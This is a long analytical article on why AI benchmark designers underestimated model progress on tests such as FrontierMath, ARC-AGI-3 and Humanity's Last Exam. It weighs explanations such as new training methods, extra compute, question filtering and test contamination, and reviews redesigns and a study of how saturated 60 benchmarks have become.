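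Tao's remark makes a better opening for an article about how fast AI is improving than Besiroglu's interval from 14% to 60%, although Besiroglu was building the test and his forecast was better. Readers who see only the quotable failed forecasts will conclude that everyone close to these benchmarks was badly wrong.

Tao has described a similar problem with claims about AI in mathematics, where "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that such announcements give the number of successes without the number of attempts. With predictions about benchmarks, people announce the failures instead. The full set of cases would include Besiroglu's forecasts, the remark about Open Problems and the many designers who predicted nothing. It would also include forecasts that expected progress to be faster than it was, such as those traders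 made in February 2025, which hardly anyone mentions now.

Some statements that look like failed predictions only described the models of the time. Burnham wrote in October 2025 that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach for "today's models". If readers overlook that phrase, he seems to predict that AI would stall below 70%, which Claude Fable 5 would have disproved. Mazeika and colleagues' "far from capable" can be misread the same way.

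Timing also makes long forecasts look worse than they may prove to be. A model could refute Tao's "several years at least" at any time after November 2024, but nothing could confirm it before November 2027. All the tests in the table except ARC-AGI-1 date from October 2023 or later, so by late 2026 hardly any forecast of three years or more had had time to come true. Igor Pak said that AI might not solve some problems for fifty years. If he meant mathematics in general, his forecast can't be confirmed until 2075.

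## Why designers underestimated the pace

On six of the fourteen tests, models improved faster than the designers, organisers or quoted experts had expected. Seven explanations are plausible, and several can apply to the same test. They also have to be consistent with the tests that lasted well, such as GPQA.

### A new method changed the trend

Designers usually judge a test's difficulty by trying it on current models. They can guess how much better larger versions of those models would do, but a new training method can make the guess useless. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham counted three such jumps in ability. Around the time of GPT-4, models became good at the easier language and question-answering tasks. Reasoning models then saturated several mathematics tests. By spring 2026, coding agents could do tasks that designers had put into benchmarks because they seemed hard.

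FrontierMath is the best example. In the interviews that Epoch AI held before o3, Tao said that models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but were very bad at learning from a failed approach. He thought this was partly because mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so the training data lacks their failed attempts. The interviewers noted that reinforcement learning on models' chains of reasoning, which OpenAI had used to train o1, might help, though none of the mathematicians had mentioned it. They thought it remained to be seen whether this would be enough. Soon afterwards, Glazer was reading long solutions in which o3-mini disputed its own steps and backtracked, which is very close to the skill Tao had found missing.

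*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) allows a broader check because it combines scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. A straight line through the leading models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, and every model that set a new high after that was a reasoning model. That fits the explanation, but the underestimate was much smaller than the shock that o3 caused. Ho and colleagues also found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95, starting in April 2024, about five months before o1-preview came out. The date is uncertain, because their method also found an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

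Reasoning training may have helped with mathematics much more than with the average test. If so, a designer could have predicted general AI progress almost correctly and still badly underestimated progress on FrontierMath.

Tier 4 counts against this explanation. Its designers revised the problems against a reasoning model, so they knew about the new method, but the tier still lasted only eleven months. GPQA also fits the explanation poorly. Its designers finished it almost a year before o1, which raised scores sharply, but the test remained useful for another year.

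The explanation can also become too flexible. If any surprise can count as a new breakthrough, the theory can account for every miss afterwards without having predicted it. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning, and suggests that gains from reasoning may soon level off, which would end exponential progress unless there were further breakthroughs. The paper appeared in February 2026, and by November the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had gone from under 1% to 100%. Either the levelling off hasn't started, or developers made a breakthrough that they haven't described.

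### Progress near zero is hard to see

Ho and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each test's scores, which in log-odds is a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha (C - D)$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is 3.0 units of log-odds, the same as a rise from 25% to 87%. On a test with 290 problems, 0.1% is less than a third of one problem, so designers can't observe the early part of that rise.

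For the same reason, Ho and colleagues suspect that their own difficulty estimates for the newest tests are too high. Nearly all the available scores are on the flat part of the curve, where a test that is slightly too hard for current models produces much the same scores as one that is far too hard.

ARC-AGI-3 fits this account well. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 7.8% on 9 July and 62.7% on 2 September. About 55 of the 62 percentage points gained came in the last eight weeks. In log-odds, the score rose by 5.8 units, and 2.8 of those came by 9 July, while the score was still below 8%. The log-odds comparison is loose, because an ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the square of a model's efficiency and isn't a share of correct answers.

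FrontierMath fits less well:

| Date | System | Score on Tiers 1–3 | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | 2% at most | −3.9 | |
| 20 December 2024 | o3, version before release | 25.2% | −1.1 | +2.8 in six weeks |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 40.3% | −0.4 | +0.7 in twelve months |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | +1.9 | +2.3 in six months |

The first jump, from 2% to 25%, was 2.8 units and took 42 days. The rest of the rise was 3.0 units (3.1 using the 88% that Claude Fable 5 scored on Tier 4) and took about 18 months, so progress was about twelve times as fast during the jump. At the later pace of 2.0 units a year, models would not have reached 25% until about April 2026. Steady progress on this scale therefore doesn't explain the jump.

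These scores come from different harnesses and two versions of the test. OpenAI reported the 40.3% for GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI later gave the year's best score as 40.7%. The errors that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 had lowered the earlier scores. Dividing those scores by the old maximum of about 57% makes the first jump 3.1 units and the rest 2.1, so the first jump stands out even more.

The different harnesses have the opposite effect. In Epoch AI's own runs, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 20% in April 2025, when o4-mini came out. That is 2.5 units in five months, about twice the average pace over the next fourteen months. Progress did accelerate, but much of the suddenness came from the conditions under which OpenAI ran o3.

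Progress on SWE-bench Verified was fairly steady. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fits a line to 14 results from October 2024 to July 2026 and finds that the odds of solving a problem multiplied by about 5.8 each year. The line accounts for 78% of the variation. This pace, 1.8 log-odds units a year, is close to FrontierMath's after its first jump.

Extrapolation also works better once scores have started to rise. FrontierMath scores in November 2024 were still too flat to extrapolate usefully. In October 2025, when the best single run had scored 29%, Epoch AI projected that scores would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 passed 70% in June, with help from the corrected answers.

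### Problems that are hard for people may be easy for models

Glazer rated every FrontierMath problem on three of the things that can make a problem hard for people, according to *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, an essay on o3. The background rating covered the knowledge a solver needs. The creativity rating estimated how many hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and the execution rating estimated how many hours it would then take to compute the answer.

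A language model is trained on far more mathematics than any one person has read and can run programs, so background and execution are relatively easy for it. The equation over the field with 5¹⁸ elements is an example. The essay's guess was that o3 had reached 25% without much creativity, by drawing on an enormous number of facts and tricks and having many chances to find one that applied. Glazer gave some support for this, saying that most of the Tier 3 solutions he had seen from models, and many in Tier 2, came from heuristic shortcuts rather than real mathematical understanding.

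Models can also fail problems that experts consider easy. In the comments on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote the hardest public FrontierMath sample problem called Matolcsi's grasshopper problem easy and very standard. He had written training material on the method. Yet o3-mini had never solved the problem when Matolcsi tried it. The commenter concluded that it was very hard to predict which problems a model would solve.

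How hard people find a question only partly predicts how hard language models find it. *RIDE* (2025) compared difficulty ratings from a contest mathematics site with models' average accuracy and found a rank correlation of −0.52, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated harder, but with many exceptions. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared models with school pupils and other test-takers. Agreement was best on reading questions, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On some history questions for fourth-graders the correlation was negative, so models tended to be less confident in the right answer where pupils did better.

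Within contest mathematics, however, human difficulty ratings predicted fairly well which problems models would solve first. Epoch AI grouped problems by their difficulty for humans on a ten-point scale. Several models scored above 95% at every level from 2 to 5, while the best score at level 6 was GPT-5's 69%.

The original FrontierMath shows the same pattern. In an early analysis of o3, Glazer said that about 40% of the problems models had solved were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. The tiers made up roughly 25%, 50% and 25% of the test, so a Tier 1 problem was about four times as likely to have been solved as a Tier 3 problem.

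At least within one subject, how hard problems are for people helps predict which ones models will solve first, though it is a poor guide to how long the harder ones will take. A mathematician may need years of training to get from contest problems to research problems, but Claude Fable 5 passed 85% on Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 at the same time.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Designers who want a low starting score can discard every question that a current model answers correctly. The remaining questions are harder on average, but the model failed some of them by chance, and others have a wrong official answer.

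Suppose designers start with 1,000 questions. On 100 of them the official answer is wrong, and no model ever gives it. The other 900 are sound. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 300 easy questions, a 50% chance on each of 300 medium ones and a 5% chance on each of 300 hard ones. The designers keep a question only if the model fails it a certain number of times in a row. They then test the same model once more. On average, they would find:

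| Failures required | Questions kept | Same model's new score | Share with wrong official answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 565 | 20.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 449 | 12.0% | 22.3% |
| 6 | 325 | 4.1% | 30.7% |

If questions are selected because a model failed them once, its score on them starts at zero by construction. It then rises to 20.6% on a retest without any improvement in the model, which makes early progress look too fast. Requiring more failures removes most of the questions the model missed through bad luck, but leaves a larger share with wrong answer keys, because a model fails those every time. With six failures required, even a perfect model would score only 69%, so later progress looks too slow.

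Two older studies had found similar effects. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used different models to filter the questions in several tests. Filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's scores, but it especially hurt a model built on the same base as the filter, whose rank never improved. A later model with a different base would therefore look better partly because the designers hadn't selected questions against it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that enough wrong labels could change which of two image-recognition models ranked higher.

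*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared several training runs of one small language model, each with a different random starting point. Adjusted for difficulty, results on HellaSwag, a test whose wrong options were chosen to fool weak models, varied about three times as much as results on MMLU. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined suspicious questions by hand. Many had labels that satisfied the rule used to build the test but not the intention behind it. Others had errors carried over from an older test or had no single best answer.

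One of the models used to filter questions for Humanity's Last Exam, o1, scored 8.0% on the finished exam, so luck and guessing added several points, not tens.

Selecting items that frontier models failed can't explain the biggest surprises either. ARC-AGI-1 and FrontierMath's original tiers had the most famous jumps in scores, and their designers did not select items this way. Humanity's Last Exam had the strictest such filter of the major tests, and models without tools still scored about 38% a year later.

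### More computing and better harnesses

A low score at release shows how a model performed under particular conditions. Designers who treat it as the model's limit overlook what longer reasoning, more attempts or better software could add. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

o3 is a more complicated case. The gap that Gülen (2025) reported between the announced version's 25% and the released version's 10% is 1.1 of the 2.8 units in FrontierMath's first jump. About 40% of the jump therefore depended on something that ordinary users didn't get.

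In October 2025, Burnham ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath's original tiers 32 times for Epoch AI to test how much repeated attempts could add. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and the 32 runs together solved 46%. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. He then gave the model 100 more tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

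This is a generous measure, since someone with 32 different answers still has to know which is right. Even so, using 32 times as much computing raised the log-odds by only 0.7, equal to about four months of progress at FrontierMath's later pace. The faulty problems may have hidden part of the gain, because extra attempts don't help when the official answer is wrong.

Other changes in conditions had modest effects. A tenfold increase in the token limit raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, about 5% of the test.

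Extra compute lets a model do sooner what it can nearly do already, but it doesn't replace a better model. In the 2024 ARC contest, for example, entrants with about a thousand times the compute did no better than the others. Most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also happened with the harness unchanged.

Tools also surprised designers, though their effect was easier to predict. Soon after o3's announcement, *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* argued that models lacked most of the aids that people rely on. A programmer can search through code, watch a program run and keep a list of remaining tasks, and a mathematician can draw a diagram. The essay predicted that giving models such aids might produce another big jump in capabilities. A little over a year later, the coding agents on Burnham's list could do much of this.

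### Training aimed at the test

Developers want good scores on well-known tests. They can train on the questions themselves, train on similar tasks, or use the scores to choose between training methods. Only training on the questions counts as contamination, but all three could help models reach high scores on a famous test sooner than on an obscure one of equal difficulty.

SWE-bench Verified is the strongest case of models having seen benchmark material in training, because OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. OpenAI also trained o3 on about 300 public ARC puzzles, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC colours without being given them.

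There is weaker evidence that companies train for whole fields. Ho and colleagues predicted each model's score on a test from its general capability. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. Ho and colleagues took this as a sign that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google on images. If they are right, a designer who extrapolates from general progress would underestimate the pace in any field that a company decides to work on.

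FrontierMath is evidence against the cruder version of the explanation. OpenAI had access to the problems, but this doesn't seem to have raised its scores, and Anthropic, which had no access, was the first to pass 85%.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns in saturation across their 60 benchmarks. Tests with private questions were about as saturated as those with public ones. More frequently cited tests were more saturated, but they were also older, and once the study controlled for age, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant (0.22, p = 0.12). The correlation between saturation and the number of developers' reports that mention a test was practically zero (0.05, p = 0.73).

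These results are not conclusive. Only four of the 60 tests were private. The sample favoured widely used tests, so it contains few neglected ones for comparison. The index measures how closely the top models are bunched, not how quickly they got there. The study is good evidence that secrecy alone doesn't make a test last, but it can't rule out that attention shortens how long it lasts.

A held-out set can likewise show whether a model has learned particular answers, but not whether the developer trained it on thousands of similar problems. Burnham suspects that companies train on many more kinds of task than outsiders can see. He also points out that a company may happen to buy training tasks that closely resemble a hidden benchmark, since it is hard for a designer to invent tasks unlike anyone else's.

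### Reasons to call a test hard

A test that all current models fail gets more attention than one on which they score 60%. Designers therefore have a motive to stress their test's difficulty and quote experts who agree. The experts may also find it hard to believe that a program will soon do what took them decades to learn.

Borcherds told Epoch AI that he gave little weight to mathematicians who said AI could never do certain things because it didn't understand them. Twenty or thirty years earlier, strong chess players had told him that computers would soon stop improving at chess, but the computers kept getting better.

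The launch of FrontierMath fits this explanation, since Epoch AI published remarks by Tao and Gowers on how hard the problems were. But Borcherds, an expert with the same motives, expected AI to overtake human researchers within about ten years. Humanity's Last Exam, despite its dramatic name, said models might answer half of its questions correctly within a year. Superforecasters, who gain nothing from a test's reputation, underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU by more than the subject experts did.

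Developers and test makers can even have reasons to want a test beaten quickly. The Decoder noted that benchmark results are crucial for attracting attention and investment, and a developer gets more of both from a sudden record on a very hard test. A friend of Matolcsi's suggested that the point of Humanity's Last Exam might be to let its makers say, once models had beaten it, that even a very hard test hadn't been enough. Nobody seems to have measured how much these motives affect what designers say.

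### Ranking the explanations

The table orders the explanations by how well the evidence supports them as causes of the misses.

| Explanation | Evidence | Could designers have known? |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Strong for the jumps of December 2024, weak for Tier 4 | That one would come, but not when |
| More compute and better harnesses | Strong, because researchers tested the same models under different conditions | Mostly, by mid-2024 |
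| Slow-looking progress near zero | Strong for ARC-AGI-3, partial for FrontierMath | Yes |
| Different difficulty for people and models | Moderate | Partly |
| Selection of failed questions | Clear mechanism, but a small effect | Yes, by 2021 |
| Training aimed at the test | Good for SWE-bench Verified, mixed elsewhere | The risk, but not its size |
| Motives to stress difficulty | Circumstantial | Yes |

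The top two reasons, new methods and more inference compute, overlap because reasoning models are partly a way to use more inference compute well. New methods rank first because a fixed model soon stops improving with more compute, as GPT-5 did over 32 runs. Designers had a clear warning about compute in June 2024, when Greenblatt raised GPT-4o's score on ARC-AGI-1 from 5% to 43% by having it write thousands of programs.

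Designers could also have allowed for another new method without knowing what it would be. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, o1-preview in September 2024, and coding agents were working well by spring 2026, so the jumps came roughly a year and a half apart. Three events are too few to establish a regular interval, but a designer who wanted a test to last three years from November 2024 would have done better to plan for two more jumps than for none.

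Predicting how far a particular jump would raise scores would have been much harder. Epoch AI tested six models for FrontierMath's launch, including o1-preview, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. On ARC-AGI-1, o1-preview scored 18%, only four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The designers of both tests had therefore tried the new method themselves, and the results gave them little reason to expect the scores o3 reached by the end of the year.

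## What designers changed, and whether it helped

Designers can't predict when AI ability will next jump, but they can build tests that hold up better when it does. They have tried at least six changes, each aimed at a particular problem. Most have made scores easier to trust, but few have clearly made a test last longer.

| Change | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | Models that memorise answers | Models that become able to solve new questions |
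| A harder new version | Scores near the maximum | Comparing new scores with old ones |
| Regular replacement of questions | Memorised answers and faulty questions | Comparison over time, and the work of upkeep |
| Adjustable difficulty | Scores near the maximum | Abilities that the task doesn't need |
| Cost or efficiency scores | Records that depend on huge amounts of computing | Several models that are both cheap and accurate |
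| Tasks that no person has done | The limit of human ability | A steady supply of tasks |

### Held-out questions

AI companies and outside testers often announced ARC scores based on different puzzles and prompts, so readers couldn't compare them. ARC Prize responded with a verification programme that recognises only scores the organisation has measured itself on hidden puzzles. It also recruited four academics in psychology and computer science to audit its testing, and in the same announcement welcomed five AI companies as donors. ARC Prize promises that donations don't affect its testing, and the auditors make this more credible, but it still takes money from companies whose models it grades.

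Humanity's Last Exam has two private sets of questions. After the release, Phan and colleagues reopened submissions, received thousands more questions, and used them to make the second set, which is of similar difficulty. Private questions help outsiders only if someone publishes scores on them, and Scale AI reports none for the original set.

Hiding the questions also doesn't keep a benchmark hard once models become more capable. Four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5 passed 85% on FrontierMath although Anthropic had no access to the private problems. Secrecy can also do some harm, because few people can look for mistakes. Most of FrontierMath's faulty answers remained in the benchmark for nineteen months.

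### New and corrected versions

A harder version of a test gives models room to improve again, but a score of 60% on it isn't comparable to 60% on the old version. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, other groups have made several variants of SWE-bench since models began to do well on the original. DeepSWE, one of the closest in purpose, has 113 problems from private code in five programming languages. Its instructions are brief, unlike the detailed ones in SWE-bench Pro.

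The testing firm Artificial Analysis recently replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its combined indices. A model's index score can therefore change even though the model hasn't. The firm can make old and new scores comparable by running older models on the new test, but only while their developers still offer them.

Scores on one version of a benchmark can't be converted to scores on another at a fixed rate. GPT-6 led a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, by 13 points on ARC-AGI-2 but by 60 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

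Corrections break the series in the same way. *HLE-Verified*, by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), presents a checked and revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the team belong to the group behind Alibaba's Qwen models, so a developer has helped revise a test that its own models may take. The corrections may still be right, but the exam's original organisers have good reason to check them.

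### Questions that keep changing

LiveBench has 18 tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and data analysis. Its designers base questions on recent contests, research papers and news articles, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. The paper *LiveBench* reports that the designers add and update questions every month. A UK government guide to running the test, also titled *LiveBench*, says that the whole set changes every six months and that the designers delay publishing the newest questions.

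New questions make memorised answers useless, but they give scores more room to rise only if they are also harder. The designers therefore release harder tasks too, so that the test can keep separating models as they improve. This makes scores difficult to compare over time. If a model improves enough to raise its score from 60% to 70%, but harder questions take ten points off, its published score stays at 60%. According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench*, each release has a fixed set of tasks and marking rules, so comparisons within a release are fair.

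LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each of its programming problems, so testers can give a model only those published after its training data ends. This stops working for newer models if no new problems are added. On 10 July 2026, the latest public release still ended with problems from April 2025, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model trained on data from early 2026 could have seen all 1,055 problems in that release. Vals AI now lists the test as archived.

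Phan and colleagues launched HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of Humanity's Last Exam that adds new questions and responds to reported errors. Both changes are sensible, but if a score then rises, readers need to know whether the model improved, the new questions were easier or the designers fixed a wrong answer.

The supply of good tasks limits how often designers can replace old ones. *AI GameStore* (2026) describes a partly automated way to make computer games for testing models. A person plays a game and describes any problems in ordinary language, then a language model rewrites the code, and they repeat this until the person is satisfied. The researchers have done all the playing themselves so far, though they think people recruited online could take over. One risk is that a model will do unusually well on games it helped to write.

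### Raising or removing the ceiling

Adamczewski told Epoch AI that he had long liked the idea of a test whose difficulty designers could keep increasing without changing the setup. MirrorCode applies that idea to software. He can make it harder by adding larger programs instead of inventing a new kind of test. But larger programs with exact specifications still don't test whether a model can work from a vague specification.

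Scoring cost and efficiency made it harder to set an ARC record with sheer computing power, but it didn't keep the tests hard for long. Prices fell within months. ARC-AGI-3 limits the credit for using fewer moves than people, so its best scores soon clustered near 100%.

Epoch AI gives three examples of optimisation tasks that have a human result to beat but no known maximum. In PostTrainBench, AI systems improve another model by training it further. In ALE-Bench, they write programs that solve problems with many constraints, and in AlgoTune they make numerical programs run faster.

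These tests can remain useful after models surpass humans, but they can still stop distinguishing between models. A program can only become so fast, and once several models get close to that limit, their scores will bunch together. Unsolved mathematics problems avoid this, but each one can't be reused after it is solved.

### Burnham's recipe

In May 2026, Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that the usual recipe for a reasoning test was obsolete. He advised designers to give up at least one of its four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy marking, and the requirement that human experts do better than AI. He thought designers still had plenty of room to try each of these changes.

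Visual tests probably take the least work to make. Burnham thought one person could still make an interesting one in a week. He hesitantly included ARC-AGI and video games in this group. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% when he wrote to above 85% four months later. Models have had trouble with photographs and spatial puzzles for longer.

For longer tasks, he suggested card games such as Magic: The Gathering. A model would play many games in a row, because that is how people become good at them. He was less hopeful about tests that require a model to keep track of many details in a huge amount of data. On one such test, GraphWalks, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

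Tasks that are hard to mark usually need human judges, and Burnham suggested using people who already judge such work. At the 2025 IMO, official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for contestants. AI systems could also enter short-story contests or submit papers to law reviews and scientific conferences.

On Epoch AI's podcast, he acknowledged that some academic fields are already short of reviewers, though AI companies could pay for their time. Human judging would also be slower than an automatic test, which anyone can run on a new model immediately. Nor does human judging by itself keep a test hard. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses human judges, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months.

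Tasks beyond human ability have held up best so far, though these tests are still new. AI has not solved most of Epoch AI's open problems or most Erdős problems.

### The study of 60 benchmarks

Individual cases can't show which changes work in general, because the tests differ in so many other ways. Akhtar and colleagues looked for patterns across 60 text-based tests. They took most of the tests from 61 documents in which AI companies reported results, and added others to fill gaps. The 23 researchers who collected the data recorded properties such as each test's age, size, format and authors.

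On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the best and fifth-best scores were 99.2% and 98.2%, which gives this value on their saturation index:

$$R = \frac{0.992 - 0.982}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.992 \times 0.008 + 0.982 \times 0.018}{\sqrt{500}}}} \approx \frac{0.0100}{0.0338} \approx 0.296, \qquad S = e^{-R^2} \approx 0.92$$

Akhtar and colleagues treat a saturation score of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 tests, 29 (48%) had high saturation or above, including 14 with very high saturation. Humanity's Last Exam had a saturation score of only 0.22. LiveBench's was 0.99 and LiveCodeBench's was 0.77, so changing the questions had not kept the leading models' results apart. The top five models on LiveBench were within 1.1 points at about 79%, which the researchers interpret as stagnation rather than completion of the task.

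The 48% depends heavily on using √500 instead of 500 in the formula. With 500, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which the study classes as low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for every test, the order of the tests stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of tests stayed in the same class, out of five. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

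About 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. When the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Older tests and those with fewer questions were more saturated.

The result for size partly follows from how the index is calculated. If MATH-500 had 50,000 questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.42. A larger test can detect smaller differences between models, but this doesn't show that models would take longer to master it.

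Like private questions, other supposed safeguards made little difference. Tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Tests in several languages were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Akhtar and colleagues were more positive about tests written by experts, which were less saturated than others of similar age. The evidence is fairly weak. The groups differed significantly in test age. ARC-AGI was one of the expert-made tests they named as lasting, but its first version has since reached an index of 1. GPQA Diamond, also expert-made, already has an index of at least 0.80 by the scores listed in the study.

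The study also recommends updating tests regularly. Its example of a test that resists saturation is Dynabench, a platform where people keep writing new questions to fool current models, but Dynabench is not one of the 60 tests in the study. The recommendation may still be right, but the study's results for LiveBench and LiveCodeBench don't support it.

Their advice to report the uncertainty in scores and decide in advance when to revise or retire a test is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on the correlations. In slides for the ICML conference, Akhtar and colleagues warn that fixed lists of tests in regulations may be especially vulnerable, because governments often can't update them as fast as the tests stop being useful.

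### Why a correlation may mislead

Designers don't choose their methods at random. Those who expect their test to become famous have more reason to hide the questions, and developers may also work harder on a famous test. Suppose that hiding the questions adds six months to a test's life, while fame takes six months away:

| | Public questions | Private questions |
|---|---|---|
| Little-known test | 24 months | 30 months |
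| Famous test | 18 months | 24 months |

If most public tests are little known and most private ones are famous, both groups last about 24 months. A researcher comparing them would conclude that keeping questions private makes no difference, even though publishing them would shorten any private test's life by six months.

Difficulty could also explain why tests written by experts last longer, since experts tend to write harder questions, and careful review might add little. Tests with known faults were more saturated in the study, but cause and effect could run the other way, because those tests were about 21 months older and people had had more time to find the faults.

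To separate these effects, designers could write one pool of questions, publish a random half, hide the rest, and compare scores on the two halves for several years. Epoch AI made a similar comparison between the FrontierMath problems OpenAI had and those held out, but it tests only whether one company benefited from access.

### Can designers keep up?

The host of Epoch AI's podcast raised a more basic objection with Burnham and Adamczewski. The host said that most tests last for months, and very good ones for a year or two. If a test costs millions of dollars and takes six months to build, models may have caught up by the time it is ready.

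The table shows how many months of use remain if models master the tasks a fixed time after the designers choose them.

| Months until models master the tasks | Use left after a six-month build | Use left after a three-month build |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12 months | 15 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 | None | 3 months |

On cost, Adamczewski replied that a good test also becomes more valuable as AI gets more powerful. If only one team had an unsaturated test, that test would be extremely valuable. Burnham suggested comparing the cost of tests with AI companies' revenue, which is growing too.

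This is a good answer for the industry as a whole, but small research groups don't receive that revenue. If AI companies pay for the tests, as OpenAI did for FrontierMath, readers have more reason to worry about the tests' independence.

Both thought larger teams could save time by doing much of the work in parallel. Adamczewski, the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode, believed that three such engineers would have made the project go much faster. He guessed that AI tools had roughly doubled his speed, but he was very unsure and noted that people are bad at estimating this.

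Some steps are harder to speed up. Burnham reviews every submission to FrontierMath: Open Problems himself, and AI systems were poor at suggesting problems that were unsolved, interesting and easy to check. He guessed it would be six months to three years before an AI system could produce a complete benchmark on request.

Burnham also recommended small trial releases. Designers would first try a task by hand with a current model, then publish a few examples from the harder end of the planned test. If models solved them, designers could move to another project before spending months on the rest. Adamczewski liked this approach and contrasted it with the academic habit of sharing nothing until a polished paper is ready.

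A trial can show that a test is already too easy, but not that it soon will be. FrontierMath would have passed such a trial only six weeks before o3's jump. Trials are useful because they limit how much designers waste on an easy test, but they don't solve the problem of sudden jumps.

Burnham thought even a test on which models scored 100% at release would be useful, because it would turn a vague impression of progress into a definite result. Such a test would help show what models can do now, but it wouldn't help rank them or measure later progress.

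### Forecasts published with tests

Designers still rarely publish forecasts with their tests. The clearest exception is from January 2025, when Phan and colleagues named a score that models might reach on Humanity's Last Exam and a date by which they might reach it.

The designers of the main 2026 benchmarks have been less specific about how long they expect them to last. None of FrontierMath: Open Problems, ARC-AGI-3 and MirrorCode seems to have been released with an estimate of how likely it was to be saturated by a given date.

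On the podcast, Burnham estimated that AI abilities jump about every 18 months. To prepare for a jump without predicting its date, he has suggested that researchers choose realistic tasks that AI clearly can't do and retry them every four months with the same method. When a model succeeded, they would have a record of earlier failures for comparison.
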